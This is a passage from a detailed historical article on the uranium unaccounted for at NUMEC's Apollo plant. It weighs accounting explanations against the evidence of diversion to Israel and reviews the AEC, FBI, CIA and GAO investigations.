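| Vault fire, February 1963 | 3.0 kg | NUMEC's records |
| Soil under a waste burial pit | 2.2 kg | Soil samples |
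| Liquid waste in storage drums | 2.0 kg | Samples |
| Total | 84.2 kg | |

Subtracting 84.2 kg from 178 kg left 93.8 kg unexplained, or 0.64 percent of everything the plant had received.

Several of these estimates were probably too low. The liquid waste was cloudy, and heavier particles would have collected at the bottom of the tank, below the point where NUMEC took its samples. The survey team thought the true discharge might be as much as 15 kg higher. It called its figure for exhaust air a minimum because inspectors had noticed that nobody measured some stacks at times when releases might have been unusually high. Either correction would shrink the unexplained amount, but not to zero.

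The team also searched for unrecorded uranium. It found 731 used air filters in storage, 704 of them not on the inventory, and estimated from their gamma rays that they held about 6.5 kg. NUMEC had also buried waste in 1962 and 1963, believing it contained almost no uranium. Workers dug up the pits with a bulldozer and a mechanical digger and sorted the contents by hand. According to GAO, they recovered about 7.4 kg. NUMEC had clearly underestimated how much uranium it was throwing away, but the pits held far too little to account for the shortage.

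The survey covered all the enriched uranium at Apollo, including some that was only slightly enriched. Mattson describes the whole 178 kg as highly enriched, but the survey's calculations do not separate highly enriched uranium from slightly enriched uranium.

### The Westinghouse contract

The shortage became a pressing problem when NUMEC tried to close its account with the Westinghouse Astronuclear Laboratory, which was making fuel for an experimental nuclear rocket engine. Westinghouse had supplied 1,013 kg of uranium-235, enriched to about 93 percent. NUMEC delivered 713 kg as finished product and owed the other 300 kg. In September 1964 an AEC inventory found 88 kg less uranium on this contract than the books showed. The AEC twice postponed the follow-up audit, partly to let a new NUMEC accountant settle in, and cancelled it in December. The November 1965 survey put the contract's loss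 at 61 kg of uranium-235, about 6 percent of what Westinghouse had supplied.

Nobody had made this product on a production scale before. Workers turned the hexafluoride into oxide, mixed it with graphite, pressed and baked it, crushed it, melted it with an electric arc, ground it up again, rounded the grains in a plasma torch and coated them with carbon. NUMEC called this "an extremely dirty and dusty process". So much of the output failed that 542 kg of uranium went back through the scrap line, and more was lost at each pass.

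In a letter of December 1965, when the shortage stood at about 55 kg, NUMEC offered two explanations. It thought the process might have lost up to 30 kg. It also said it had run different customers' scrap through the recovery equipment without fully cleaning it between batches. On earlier scrap jobs, totalling 1,020 kg, NUMEC had assumed a loss of 1.5 percent, or 15 kg. Two later jobs that it kept separate lost 4.1 and about 3 percent. If the true rate had been 3.5 percent, the earlier jobs would have lost about 36 kg, and NUMEC would have unknowingly made up the 21 kg difference with other customers' uranium. Westinghouse's was the last large account still open, so the accumulated shortage would have appeared there.

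There is good evidence that NUMEC mixed uranium from different jobs. GAO found that NUMEC had returned more uranium to the Westinghouse account than it owed, but that this uranium contained 67 kg too little uranium-235. That can happen only if it included less enriched uranium from other jobs. The AEC survey team also thought it highly probable that Westinghouse's uranium had gone into other accounts.

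However, moving uranium between customers cannot change the plant's total. Mixing explains why the shortage appeared on one contract, but only higher process losses, bad measurements or removal can explain the 178 kg. NUMEC's 30 kg was a guess, and the survey team pointed out that part of such a loss should have turned up in filters, glove boxes or waste. When the team asked for production records to check this, it learned that supervisors had inadvertently destroyed many of them during a clean-up at the time of a strike in early 1964. AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg told Congress's atomic energy committee in February 1966 that nobody could any longer say when the losses had occurred, so nobody could rule out theft.

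### How much a small error could hide

By the end of 1966, NUMEC had reported losing a total of about 260 kg of uranium. GAO put this at 1.2 percent of receipts, which were recorded as 21,750 kg.

If NUMEC's measurements of incoming uranium had all read 1 percent low, the plant would have held about 220 kg more uranium-235 than its books showed, and someone could have removed all of it without creating a shortage. If all of it was highly enriched, that is almost nine times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg. Measurements that read 1 percent high would have produced an apparent shortage of about 220 kg without any theft. One significant quantity was about 0.11 percent of receipts, so the books could have revealed a loss of that size only if their combined bias stayed below roughly that percentage. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of batches, but a bias in a scale or a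 sampling method adds up.

A measurement bias of 1 percent across the whole plant is unlikely. NUMEC and Westinghouse each measured the finished product that passed between them, and their totals for uranium-235 over the whole contract differed by only 37 grams. Sludge, ash and dirty filters are harder to measure than clean product, and in spring 1967 about half of NUMEC's uranium was in scrap residues. Errors of several percent are plausible for scrap. If the same share of the December 1966 inventory of 1,625 kg was scrap, an error of even a few percent in measuring it would come to one significant quantity.

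Between the 1965 survey and the end of 1966, NUMEC received about 7,060 kg more uranium and lost about 82 kg more, so the loss rate was again close to 1.2 percent. Steady losses in proportion to the work done suggest waste in processing more than a single large theft, though someone taking a little from each batch would produce the same pattern.

### Uranium as a debt

The AEC had decided in 1955 not to impose detailed accounting or security rules on private licensees. It concluded that "prudent businessmen" would guard enriched uranium for their own sakes, because the material was expensive, licensees had to pay for what they lost, and the law provided for severe punishment, including death for some offences committed to help a foreign nation. In February 1966, senior staff told the commissioners that the accounting system rested on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility"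 and so might not reveal deliberate, systematic diversion, according to minutes that Mattson published.

The government therefore treated a shortage mainly as a debt. In November 1965, months before the survey team issued its report, NUMEC agreed to pay about $1.13 million within a year for the Westinghouse uranium it still owed. It returned some of the uranium and paid about $834,000 for the remaining 67 kg, plus about $95,000 in interest and use charges. GAO concluded that this reasonably protected the government's financial interest.

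The price of missing uranium was far too low to deter diversion to a government that wanted a bomb. NUMEC's inventory at the end of 1966 was worth about $12,000 per kilogram of uranium-235, or about $300,000 for a significant quantity. A businessman would have tried hard not to lose that much, but such a government could easily have reimbursed him. Paying for the loss also reduced the chance of an inquiry. The survey team's report noted that a company liable for its losses would not normally have received such close scrutiny.

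The reporting rules left a similar gap. Robert Hollingsworth, the AEC's general manager, told the same committee that licensees had to report promptly any losses "other than normal operating losses". They could leave normal losses for a routine report every six months, and a plant that didn't know its normal loss rate could report almost any loss as normal. The AEC also did not check the quantities in shipments, even those going abroad. For NUMEC's 28 foreign contracts, the commission reviewed the shipper's procedures and compared the shipper's figures with the receiver's. This could expose a shipper's carelessness, but not a false figure that the shipper and receiver had agreed on.

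AEC inspectors noticed the poor records, but the commission mostly responded with suggestions. In 1962 a headquarters team found that NUMEC could not tell where in the plant it was losing uranium and had gone more than a year without an inventory. The AEC's New York office objected that the team had applied standards meant for government plants, and proposed "generally accepted business standards" instead. GAO knew of no such standards for nuclear material. Detailed surveys kept finding the same faults, but officials who made short visits repeatedly praised the company. After a one-day visit in February 1963, for example, the AEC's Oak Ridge office called NUMEC's performance "very commendable".

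Charles Keller, who led Oak Ridge's oversight of the plant's accounts, told the FBI in 1979 that he blamed sloppy operations, missing records and improper sampling for the losses. But he added that if he were a thief, he would pick a plant run as carelessly as this one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, studied the plant's safeguards at the request of Congressman Morris Udall and concluded in 1980 that an insider could have taken significant quantities in the mid-1960s without detection. The study found no evidence that a theft had or had not occurred, "only that the system would not have been able to detect a theft". Victor Gilinsky and Roger Mattson, two former NRC officials, quote this conclusion in a 2010 article that the Institute for Research: Middle Eastern Policy (2011) attached to a request for government records.

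### Stricter rules

In April 1966 AEC surveyors received orders to look into the size and probable causes of losses at companies like NUMEC. Earlier surveys there had mainly tested whether the reported figures were right. In May the AEC stopped relying on the uranium's value. Amendments approved in January 1967 required licensees with more than a minimum amount of material to write down their control procedures, submit them to the AEC and take an inventory at least once a year.

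By late 1966 NUMEC had carried out or begun 12 of the survey team's 13 recommendations, but the AEC still rejected its September inventory, which left out about 590 filters and containers of combustible waste. GAO thought the AEC should have stationed an inspector at the plant. It also criticised the AEC for judging NUMEC by criteria the agency had never clearly explained. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later published such criteria, for example in its *Standard Format and Content Acceptance Criteria for the Material Control and Accounting*, which gave guidance for a reform of the accounting rules.

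The law on physical protection had been just as weak. *A Safeguards Case Study of the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation* (Altman, Hockert and Quinn, 1980), the NRC study that Udall had requested, found that AEC regulations imposed no physical security requirements in 1964. NUMEC had to follow the commission's internal security manual only because it held government contracts and classified material. For pure compounds of uranium enriched above 80 percent, the manual's strictest protection applied only to quantities above 75 kg of uranium-235, three times the later significant quantity. The manual exempted residues and sludges that needed very complex processing, which were also the hardest materials to measure.

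On 1 October 1964, the AEC dropped even these requirements for unclassified material if the company was liable for losses. Two weeks later, it told NUMEC that the plant's shortages were unacceptably large. The change may have made little difference at Apollo, since an inspection in 1966 found that the plant still met the old standard.

Altman and colleagues compared the plant's protection in 1964 and 1977, including measures such as exit searches, a two-person rule and detectors for nuclear material. NRC evaluators still wanted improvements in 1977, but Altman and colleagues considered these minor beside the changes since 1964. In the mid-1970s GAO reported that the agency running the government's own nuclear plants had set no physical security requirements for unclassified enriched uranium in quantities below 5 kg. A thief could have collected a significant quantity in six such lots. Better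 accounting could not fully close this gap because, as GAO's *Reconciliation of Special Nuclear Material Unaccounted For* (1978) notes, the available measurement methods also had limits.

### The count after the plant closed

The oil company ARCO bought NUMEC in 1967, and Babcock & Wilcox took over the plant in 1971. The Apollo plant stopped processing highly enriched uranium in 1978, and Babcock & Wilcox began taking it apart. In May 1982 the NRC sent the FBI a summary of the results. The cumulative inventory difference from 1957 to 1978 was 463 kg of uranium-235. Workers had recovered 95 kg, and measurements suggested that another 31 kg remained in the walls and floors.

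463 − 95 − 31 = 337 kg

The building had therefore held 126 kg, more than all the uranium the AEC could not explain in 1965. A plant can absorb that much without anyone noticing, but the deposits had built up over 21 years, so it is unclear from this total how much of the 1965 shortage was still inside. Demolition crews found about a quarter of the missing uranium, not all of it as is popularly claimed.

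The Energy Department later calculated a similar total, 345 kg, with 269 kg missing through 1968 and 76 kg after that. The 269 kg is hard to compare with the earlier counts. Mattson compares it with the 1965 figure of 178 kg, which includes known losses. In their 2010 article, he and Gilinsky instead compare it with the roughly 100 kg that the AEC could not explain, and conclude that even more uranium disappeared between 1966 and 1968 than before. If the department's figure also includes known losses, the increase was much smaller, and the final 337 kg probably still includes much of the uranium that went down the drains and up the stacks before 1965.

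Gilinsky and Mattson calculate that Apollo lost more than 2 percent of the highly enriched uranium it processed up to 1968, but less than 0.2 percent over the following ten years. They add in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* (2014) that NUMEC's unexplained losses were a significantly larger share of its throughput than at other firms. The AEC's survey team had also found NUMEC's losses higher than elsewhere, but not so much higher "as to be unexpected". Shapiro left in October 1970, and accounting and security reached the industry's normal standard only under Babcock & Wilcox. Either cleaner work and better measurement or an end to theft could explain the drop in losses.

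## Whether the missing NUMEC uranium went to Israel

Nobody has proved that uranium from Apollo reached Israel, and prosecutors never charged Zalman Shapiro, NUMEC's founder, or anyone else. But the evidence is stronger than American officials suggested in the 1970s, when they routinely told the public there was "no evidence" of theft. The most important evidence is a report that the CIA found highly enriched uranium near Dimona that had come from an American plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. If the details are right, the find is very hard to explain innocently, but the CIA has never released the measurements. Most of the other evidence shows only that Shapiro had close ties to Israel and that a theft would have been easy.

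### The uranium near Dimona

According to Gilinsky and Mattson, the CIA took environmental samples in Israel in 1968 and found highly enriched uranium in them. The agency seems to have started from this unexplained uranium and then looked for a possible source. Its outline for a February 1978 briefing, which Mattson published, mentions a "process of deductive reasoning" about how the uranium was obtained, followed by the words "NUMEC" and "Shapiro".

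The argument that the uranium came from NUMEC depends on how enriched it was. Portsmouth was the only plant that enriched uranium to 97.7 percent. All of this uranium went into fuel for American naval reactors, and NUMEC processed some of it. The United States had legally exported highly enriched uranium to Israel for a research reactor at Nahal Soreq, about 100 km from Dimona, but that fuel was 93 percent enriched, so a sample at 97.7 percent could not have come from the legal exports.

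The weak point is the enrichment figure of 97.7 percent. Mattson cites no released CIA record that gives an enrichment level for the sample, and at one point he writes only that "if" it was 97.7 percent, it must have come from Portsmouth. Accounts from the 1970s mention a Portsmouth "signature", but 93 percent uranium from the same plant might also have carried it.

The difference matters because the shortage at Apollo first became pressing on the Westinghouse rocket contract, which used uranium enriched to about 93 percent. A sample at 93 percent would match both the Westinghouse uranium and the legal exports, so it would prove little. A sample at 97.7 percent would rule out the exports, but it would point to NUMEC's naval work rather than the Westinghouse contract, and NUMEC was not the only firm that handled naval fuel.

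Nobody can tell from traces of uranium how much arrived. An Israeli scientist worked at NUMEC for nine months, according to Courthouse News Service, and NUMEC exported equipment to Israel. The AEC's surveyors had counted uranium leaving the plant on laundry and shoe covers. A few particles could have reached Israel in the same way, on somebody's belongings or inside a machine. That explanation would be much less plausible if the CIA found many particles at several places around Dimona, but the agency has not disclosed how many it found or where.

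### How one finding became several reports

At least six accounts connect the missing uranium with Israel or describe enriched uranium found there. Most of them probably go back to the same CIA files, so they may not be independent confirmation.

| Date | Account | Probable source |
|---|---|---|
| February 1976 | Carl Duckett, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, briefs the NRC | CIA files and his own knowledge |
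| July 1977 | Theodore Shackley, a senior CIA operations officer, briefs three energy officials | CIA files |
| 21 June 1978 | Two Energy Department inspectors tell Glenn Seaborg, the former AEC chairman, about Portsmouth uranium in Israel | Probably the officials Shackley briefed |
| 26 June 1978 | The BBC programme *Panorama* reports traces near a "security zone" | An unnamed agent's report, and an interview with Duckett |
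| January 1979 | The Washington Star reports a Portsmouth signature | One of the officials Shackley briefed |
| 1991 | Seymour Hersh's book *The Samson Option* describes traces near Dimona | Duckett |

Writers cite Seaborg's note of his conversation more often than any other document, because he was a chemist who generally defended Shapiro. But the two inspectors who spoke to him, Bill Knauf and Jim Anderson, were then investigating what energy officials had told Congress about NUMEC. Records of the Energy Department's inspector general show that in May 1978 they had interviewed Robert Fri, former acting head of the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which had inherited the AEC's research and weapons work. The office also interviewed two generals on Fri's staff, Edward Giller and Alfred Starbird, that month. All three had attended Shackley's briefing, so the inspectors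 were probably passing on what the CIA had told ERDA a year earlier.

In the same conversation, either Seaborg or the inspectors (it is unclear from the note which) pointed out that the United States had officially sold such uranium to Israel, and that the sample might have come from those sales. Mattson replies that the exports were 93 percent enriched. That answers the objection only if the sample was 97.7 percent enriched, and whoever raised the objection evidently did not know of such a figure or did not see its significance.

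Hersh's account counts against diversion, though it also relies on Duckett. Hersh wrote that the traces resembled the enriched products sent to Shapiro's plant, but that Duckett and other investigators acknowledged "no meaningful correlation". Mattson rejects this claim, which is hard to reconcile with what Duckett told the NRC. Duckett may have meant only that nobody could match the traces to a particular batch at Apollo, which would be a much smaller concession. Without the laboratory results, readers have only these two reports of Duckett's opinion to judge by.

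Giller raised a more basic doubt after Shackley's briefing. He thought even careful analysis could be based on poor information if the material had come through human sources. If an agent collected the sample, the CIA had to trust that person about where it came from.

### A tip about irradiators and a witness on the loading dock

In November 1968 a confidential source gave the FBI a four-page description of how NUMEC packed its food irradiators, machines that treat food with radiation. The source said it would have been "a simple matter" to put large quantities of highly enriched uranium inside and ship them to Israel, but did not claim that anyone had done so. NUMEC had a joint company, ISORAD, with Israel's atomic energy commission, so shipments to Israel would not have looked unusual.

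The only person known to have described a shipment was a former NUMEC worker whom the FBI interviewed on 21 March 1980. The interview is an exhibit to a lawsuit by Grant Smith, a researcher who has campaigned for release of the NUMEC files (Smith, in *Complaint for Injunctive Relief*, 2015). The worker said he went out to the loading dock for air one night in late March or early April 1965 and saw Shapiro pacing while a foreman and a driver packed storage tubes into steel cabinets on a truck. The tubes held small aluminium canisters of the kind the plant used for highly enriched uranium. He read on the shipping order that the cargo was going to Israel by sea, and then an armed guard ordered him away. The next day, he said, the personnel manager threatened to fire him if he talked.

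His account is specific and physically possible. He described four or five cabinets, three tubes in the one he watched being loaded, and three or four canisters in each tube. If the other cabinets were packed the same way, the truck carried 36 to 60 canisters of about 0.7 litres each, enough for tens of kilograms of uranium oxide. He said the scene struck him as odd because the plant normally shipped this material in cement-lined drums, usually by day, and he rarely saw Shapiro in the manufacturing area.

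However, he gave this account 15 years later, after newspapers had linked Shapiro to the missing uranium. The plant's later owner had fired him in 1978 after a dispute over an illness he attributed to his work. He also told the agents that the losses stopped when Atlantic Richfield bought the company in 1967, but inventories showed large losses through 1968. NUMEC regularly made lawful nuclear shipments to Israel, so the destination alone would not have been suspicious. Mattson found no record of why the FBI dropped the matter.

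The date is another difficulty, because AEC inspectors had already found the Westinghouse account 88 kg short in September 1964, six months before the night he described. A truckload in spring 1965 could have added to the plant's total shortage, but it cannot explain the shortage that first alarmed the inspectors.

Smith's complaint combines the worker's story and the earlier tip into a claim that Shapiro and his accomplices packed canisters into irradiators. In the FBI's record, the worker described cabinets with gauges on the front and equipment that looked like lathes, and guessed that it came from the part of the plant that made pellets. He did not mention irradiators. The worker's account and the tip appear to be independent of each other and of the CIA's samples, but they describe different methods.

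### What Duckett and Hadden believed

Duckett told NRC officials in February 1976 that the CIA believed the missing uranium had gone to Israel and been used in its bombs. Gilinsky, then an NRC commissioner, was present. Duckett gave some of his reasoning in a later interview, a page of which is reproduced in *Initial Request* (2011), a records request from Smith's institute, IRmep. He said that Israeli pilots had practised a type of bombing run in A-4 jets that made sense only for delivering a nuclear weapon. He added that by 1976 the CIA considered the NUMEC question academic because it thought Israel could already use plutonium from Dimona.

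The bombing practice is evidence that Israel had nuclear weapons or expected to have them, but it doesn't show where the material came from. Duckett's memory was also imperfect. He said that 200 tons of unenriched uranium had reached Israel from Argentina through a West German intermediary, but he seems to have combined Israel's Argentine purchases with the 200-ton Plumbat cargo of 1968.

Mattson thinks John Hadden, the CIA's station chief in Tel Aviv from 1963 to 1967, probably wrote a March 1972 CIA memorandum that lists eleven facts bearing on a possible diversion. The memorandum concluded that the government must assume for security purposes that diversion by Shapiro and his associates was a "distinct possibility". This was a recommendation about what risk to plan for, well short of a finding that diversion had occurred. Hadden later called NUMEC an Israeli operation "from the beginning",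 but the CIA could not trace the money that would have shown this.

The BBC asked Hadden in 1978 whether a secret removal would fit Israeli practice. He replied that removing "a pound or two" at a time would be much easier than abducting Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official whom Israeli agents had seized in Argentina. Smith says this answer disclosed that Rafi Eitan, who had organised the abduction, was complicit in the theft. In the transcript, though, Hadden was describing what the Israelis were good at, and he did not name Eitan. At that rate, it would have taken roughly 100 to 200 trips to remove the 94 kg that the AEC could not explain in 1965.

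The 1972 memorandum also mentions a strike in January 1964, during which a fire destroyed NUMEC's shipping records. According to Courthouse News Service, the CIA considered the three weeks of the strike the most likely time for a diversion or for covering one up. The AEC's surveyors had heard that supervisors accidentally destroyed production records during a clean-up. The missing records make a theft harder to rule out, but they don't show that one took place.

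The accounts therefore differ on whether the uranium left during a strike in 1964, on a truck in 1965, or a little at a time over months. Israel could in principle have used more than one method, but because of these differences, the accounts do not corroborate one another.

### The four visitors of September 1968

On 10 September 1968 four Israeli officials visited the Apollo plant. The AEC had approved the visit by telephone, and NUMEC supplied their real names but uninformative job descriptions.

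| Visitor | Description given | Actual position, according to Mattson |
|---|---|---|
| Avraham Hermoni | Scientific counsellor, Israeli embassy | LAKAM's chief in Washington; former technical director of Israel's weapons development authority |
| Ephraim Biegun | Department of Electronics | Head of Shin Bet's technical department |
| Abraham Bendor | Department of Electronics | Deputy director of a covert operations unit |
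| Rafi Eitan | Ministry of Defence | Director of the same unit, on assignment to LAKAM |

NUMEC's security manager told the AEC that the visitors had met Shapiro and four members of the company's energy conversion department to discuss plutonium-powered electric generators. The subject was probably genuine. Shapiro afterwards asked Seaborg about the rules for exporting such generators, and the FBI learned that he discussed them again with Hermoni and Biegun on 30 September. Intelligence services also had an obvious use for a power source that could run hidden equipment for years. The topic explains Biegun's presence better than Eitan's, since Eitan ran operations and was not an engineer.

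The visit cannot have caused a shortage that inspectors had found three years earlier. Gilinsky and Mattson note that NUMEC's unexplained losses continued through 1968, so the visit could still have been connected to a later theft. But by September the FBI was already investigating Shapiro, and in November it was tapping his home telephone. Its agents learned a good deal about his contacts with Israelis but reported no removal of uranium.

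They did learn that Hermoni had met Shapiro and a group of American scientists and technicians at Shapiro's home on 3 November. Shapiro later told the AEC that the group had discussed how to help Israel solve technical problems. In June 1969 he met Jeruham Kafkafi, one of Hermoni's subordinates, at Pittsburgh airport, and he lost his composure only when AEC interviewers pressed him about it. These contacts are good evidence that LAKAM was cultivating Shapiro and that he wanted to help Israel. They would matter even if no uranium was stolen, because he had access to classified work. Eitan's later career, which included running the American spy Jonathan Pollard, has made the 1968 visit seem more incriminating than it could have at the time.

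Gilinsky and Mattson treat the visit as part of a wider case. They argue that NUMEC lost an unusually large share of its uranium, that the plant was easy to rob, that the AEC did not check its shipments to Israel, and that its owners and managers knew senior Israeli intelligence and nuclear officials. Israel also had a strong motive to obtain enriched uranium before Dimona could supply enough plutonium. They add that passing up such a chance would have been out of character for Israeli intelligence. That last argument is weak because it could support almost any accusation against a bold spy service. The other arguments make Apollo the most likely American source if Israel stole uranium, but only the CIA's samples link any uranium to Israel.

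### The case for ordinary losses

Charles Keller, the Oak Ridge official who blamed carelessness for most of the shortage, also told the FBI in November 1979 that removing even 50 kg would have required a great deal of collusion. He said false shipping papers would have required an accomplice at the receiving plant. His opinion carries weight because he took part in the 1965 inventory. But the allegation assumes that NUMEC's president was involved and that the receiver was a foreign government, which would have made collusion much easier.

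In 1976, FBI agents argued that NUMEC's equipment was so primitive that high processing losses were to be expected, and that the company could have stolen a sizeable amount only by being "incredibly efficient" with the rest. This is a good argument against the theft of all 94 kg that the AEC could not explain, but a much weaker one against a smaller theft. Someone could have taken 25 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity, and left 69 kg to be explained by unmeasured waste. Keller could be right about where most of the uranium went even if some of it was stolen.

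Fri told the inspector general's staff that a real accounting difference was more believable than Shapiro "diverting" uranium to Israel in heavy suitcases. That comparison makes diversion seem less plausible than it was, because the plant routinely sent sealed freight abroad and had better ways to smuggle uranium than in suitcases. Fri also acknowledged that a successful diversion remained a possible explanation, based on highly circumstantial evidence.

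Shapiro always denied the accusation. On 27 June 1977 he told two FBI agents that there had never been a diversion and that the chance of anyone managing one was minuscule. He also said he had never knowingly been in contact with foreign intelligence officers. Mattson lists nine Israeli officials with intelligence backgrounds whom he had met, including LAKAM's head, Binyamin Blumberg. Some of them held ordinary titles, so Shapiro may not have known what they did, but it is hard to believe that he suspected none of them. Even if his denial of these contacts was false, his denial of theft may still have been true. He repeated his case to Congressman Morris Udall in December 1978, with three lawyers present and not under oath. He died in 2016, aged 96.

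CIA officials also said repeatedly that they lacked proof. In August 1977 Shackley told Udall that the agency had never obtained "hard intelligence" clearly linking NUMEC to Israeli uranium weapons. In February 1978 the CIA told the NRC that it had no hard evidence, but that a series of facts had led it to consider diversion "a likely possibility". These statements are consistent with each other and with a real but inconclusive sample. CIA staff disagreed about the case, according to the GAO's 1978 report.

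The official phrase "no evidence" hid that disagreement. Clifford Smith, who directed work on nuclear material safety at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said in the commission's *Inquiry into the Testimony of the Executive Director for Operations* (1978) that he took "evidence" to mean hard evidence, not speculation. He recalled that Gilinsky objected to the phrase in August 1977 and warned colleagues to be careful with it. According to Smith, Gilinsky said that the CIA had described suspicious events but "nothing definite", and that intelligence officials were divided. Gilinsky's later confidence that Israel took the uranium therefore came from evidence he saw or reassessed after that date.

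### Ten years without a theft investigation

The AEC had the best chance to find out in early 1966, when memories were fresh and the workers were still at the plant. On 14 February its staff told the commissioners that they had no evidence or suspicion of diversion but could not say unequivocally that none had occurred. The same day, Seaborg wrote to Congress's atomic energy committee that an FBI inquiry was "not now warranted" because there was no evidence or suspicion of a crime. Mattson notes that nobody had looked for such evidence, so its absence meant little. He and Gilinsky think the AEC feared that publicity would reveal how little control it had over private firms and would damage its nuclear power programme.

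FBI agents interviewed Shapiro in June 1966, at the AEC's request, to find out whether he should have registered as an agent of a foreign government. He told them about ISORAD and his meetings with Israel's science attaché. They did not ask him about the missing uranium.

CIA director Richard Helms reopened the matter on 2 April 1968 with a letter to Attorney General Ramsey Clark. He described the shortage and passed on the AEC's view that it had found no evidence of diversion. The next passage is redacted. Helms then wrote that it was critical to establish whether Israel could now make nuclear weapons, and asked for a "discreet intelligence investigation" of Shapiro's relationship with the Israeli government. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover approved it, but noted that he doubted the "advisability of getting into this".

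Helms had thus asked about Shapiro's loyalties, not how uranium might have left the plant, and the FBI largely investigated those loyalties. In January 1969 its Pittsburgh office reported that the question of diversion "has not been resolved" and that the few people interviewed had offered suspicions but nothing concrete. It advised against questioning Shapiro, partly because this would alert his associates. It also noted that he was highly regarded in Jewish organisations with some influence in the country.

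In February 1969 Hoover sent the AEC a 56-page report and asked what it would do about Shapiro's security clearance and NUMEC's classified contracts. The AEC interviewed Shapiro that August and decided to take no further action. On 3 September Hoover told Helms that the FBI was ending its active investigation. He wrote that the only effective remedy would have been to cut off Shapiro's access to secrets, which only the AEC could do. Helms pressed for further wiretaps and surveillance, but Hoover refused.

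The AEC eventually avoided deciding whether to give Shapiro a higher clearance. In 1970 Attorney General John Mitchell wanted to deny it without a hearing, but the commissioners objected that this would deprive Shapiro of due process. One commissioner, James Ramey, helped him find a job at Westinghouse that required no clearance. This was fair to Shapiro, who had not been charged, and it spared the government a hearing at which it might have had to disclose its wiretaps.

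President Lyndon Johnson's role in the NUMEC affair is often exaggerated. Duckett recalled that in 1968 Helms told Johnson about a draft estimate that Israel had nuclear weapons, and that Johnson replied, "Don't tell anyone else". Smith treats this as an order to suppress the findings about NUMEC, but in Duckett's account Johnson was reacting to the conclusion that Israel had the bomb. Duckett also said he had never heard even a rumour that the United States had deliberately let uranium go to Israel.

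### Levi, Brzezinski and the GAO

Duckett's briefing in 1976 alarmed the NRC's chairman, William Anders, who informed the White House. President Gerald Ford then asked Attorney General Edward Levi to look into the case. On 22 April Levi told Ford that because the FBI had never investigated the loss, the Justice Department could not say there was no evidence to support a criminal charge. Without accusing anyone, he listed ten laws that somebody might have broken, to show what should be investigated. Three concerned conspiracy, helping an offender after a crime and concealing a felony, which Mattson reads as a reference to federal officials. The list led to the first FBI investigation of the uranium's disappearance, more than ten years after the AEC's survey.

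According to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the FBI used six senior agents full time and conducted hundreds of interviews. The agents complained in August 1976 that they had "none of the tools necessary". The CIA held back part of what it knew, as Shackley acknowledged in a paper prepared for an FBI briefing in May 1977. The agents he briefed said that what he told them was not new. In April 1977 the CIA's general counsel, Anthony Lapham, had questioned the decision to withhold information from the FBI and ERDA, writing that the claim of no evidence was "difficult to square with our intelligence information".

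President Jimmy Carter's administration inherited the problem as ERDA was preparing to publish figures for nuclear material missing across the country. On 28 July 1977 John Marcum of the National Security Council staff called the CIA's case "persuasive, though not conclusive" and warned that Carter could no longer plausibly claim not to know about it. Five days later Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, wrote to the president that a diversion might have occurred but that no evidence proved it. He added that every piece of evidence for one conclusion was matched by a piece for the other.

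Brzezinski also advised that the administration should try to keep press attention on ERDA's technical explanations and, if necessary, on the FBI's work, "and away from the CIA's information". He was particularly concerned because Secretary of State Cyrus Vance was about to travel to the Middle East. The memo is good evidence that diplomacy influenced what the public heard, but it does not show that Brzezinski thought the theft had happened, since he told Carter privately that the question came down to instinct.

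Gilinsky and Mattson criticise the memo in which Brzezinski told Carter that only 56 kg remained unexplained, a figure they call too low by about a factor of six. Their comparison is too harsh because it uses a figure of more than 330 kg, which matches the final balance for the plant's whole life, while the Energy Department's count through 1968 was 269 kg. Even so, 56 kg was well below the 94 kg that the AEC could not explain in 1965. Brzezinski also told Carter that the FBI had concluded its investigation, but it continued for at least two more years, during which the FBI interviewed the loading-dock worker.

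ERDA published its figures on 4 August, and its officials testified to a House subcommittee four days later. In April 1979, the Energy Department's inspector general reported that facts indicated a witness might have deliberately testified inaccurately about what intelligence agencies believed. The Justice Department considered the evidence insufficient to show a crime.

Congress had meanwhile asked the GAO to investigate the alleged theft and an alleged cover-up. The GAO's report of December 1978 stated that it "cannot say whether or not there was a diversion", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*. FBI agents told the auditors that circumstantial information could lead someone to conclude that uranium had been diverted, but that there was no substantive proof. The CIA and FBI repeatedly refused to give the auditors documents.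 GAO's *Request for Information Relating to Report on Nuclear Diversion* (1979) says that those files were vital to a complete investigation but that the office had no power to compel their release. Because the GAO lacked those files, its inability to reach a conclusion is weak evidence for either side.

Justice Department lawyers learned only in 1978, from a letter by Senator Howard Baker, that the CIA held many relevant documents. They reviewed thousands of them and in April 1979 planned further work for the FBI. The investigation ended in the early 1980s without an indictment.

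### Releases since 2016 and what is still secret

Mattson published 42 documents in 2016, many of them obtained through Smith's lawsuit and through appeals to a government declassification panel. The most relevant later release came in December 2017, when the CIA disclosed more of a 1974 intelligence estimate. The estimate said that Israel had probably obtained some weapons-grade uranium several years earlier. In a footnote, the AEC's representative said he had no information to support this. Smith's *In 1974 CIA Claimed Israeli Nuclear Missiles Could Hit Neighbors* takes the statement about uranium as a clear reference to NUMEC. The passage does not name the plant, but the Energy Department's inspector general included an excerpt from an August 1974 estimate among the exhibits on NUMEC, which makes Smith's reading more plausible. The estimate also shows that others shared Duckett and Hadden's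 belief, though it may have been based on the same samples.

Other releases have added less. In 2021 the CIA posted Smith's records request, along with the page of Duckett's interview that had been public since the 1970s. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, published 20 documents, including an early American report that Dimona would have a plant for separating plutonium. That report concerns Israel's main route to the bomb, not the uranium from Apollo. According to *Demanding the United States end its decades-long policy of nuclear ambiguity* (2026), an article reposted on a blog, Representative Joaquin Castro and other House Democrats asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio in May 2026 to end the policy of official silence about Israel's nuclear weapons.

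The CIA says it withholds its remaining files to protect intelligence sources and methods. An internal 1978 memo, among the exhibits to Smith's complaint, also mentions protecting "a sensitive and valuable liaison equity", which probably means the CIA's relationship with Israeli intelligence. Both reasons could have been genuine in 1978, but they are harder to accept for a laboratory measurement made in the 1960s, which the CIA could release without naming whoever collected the sample.

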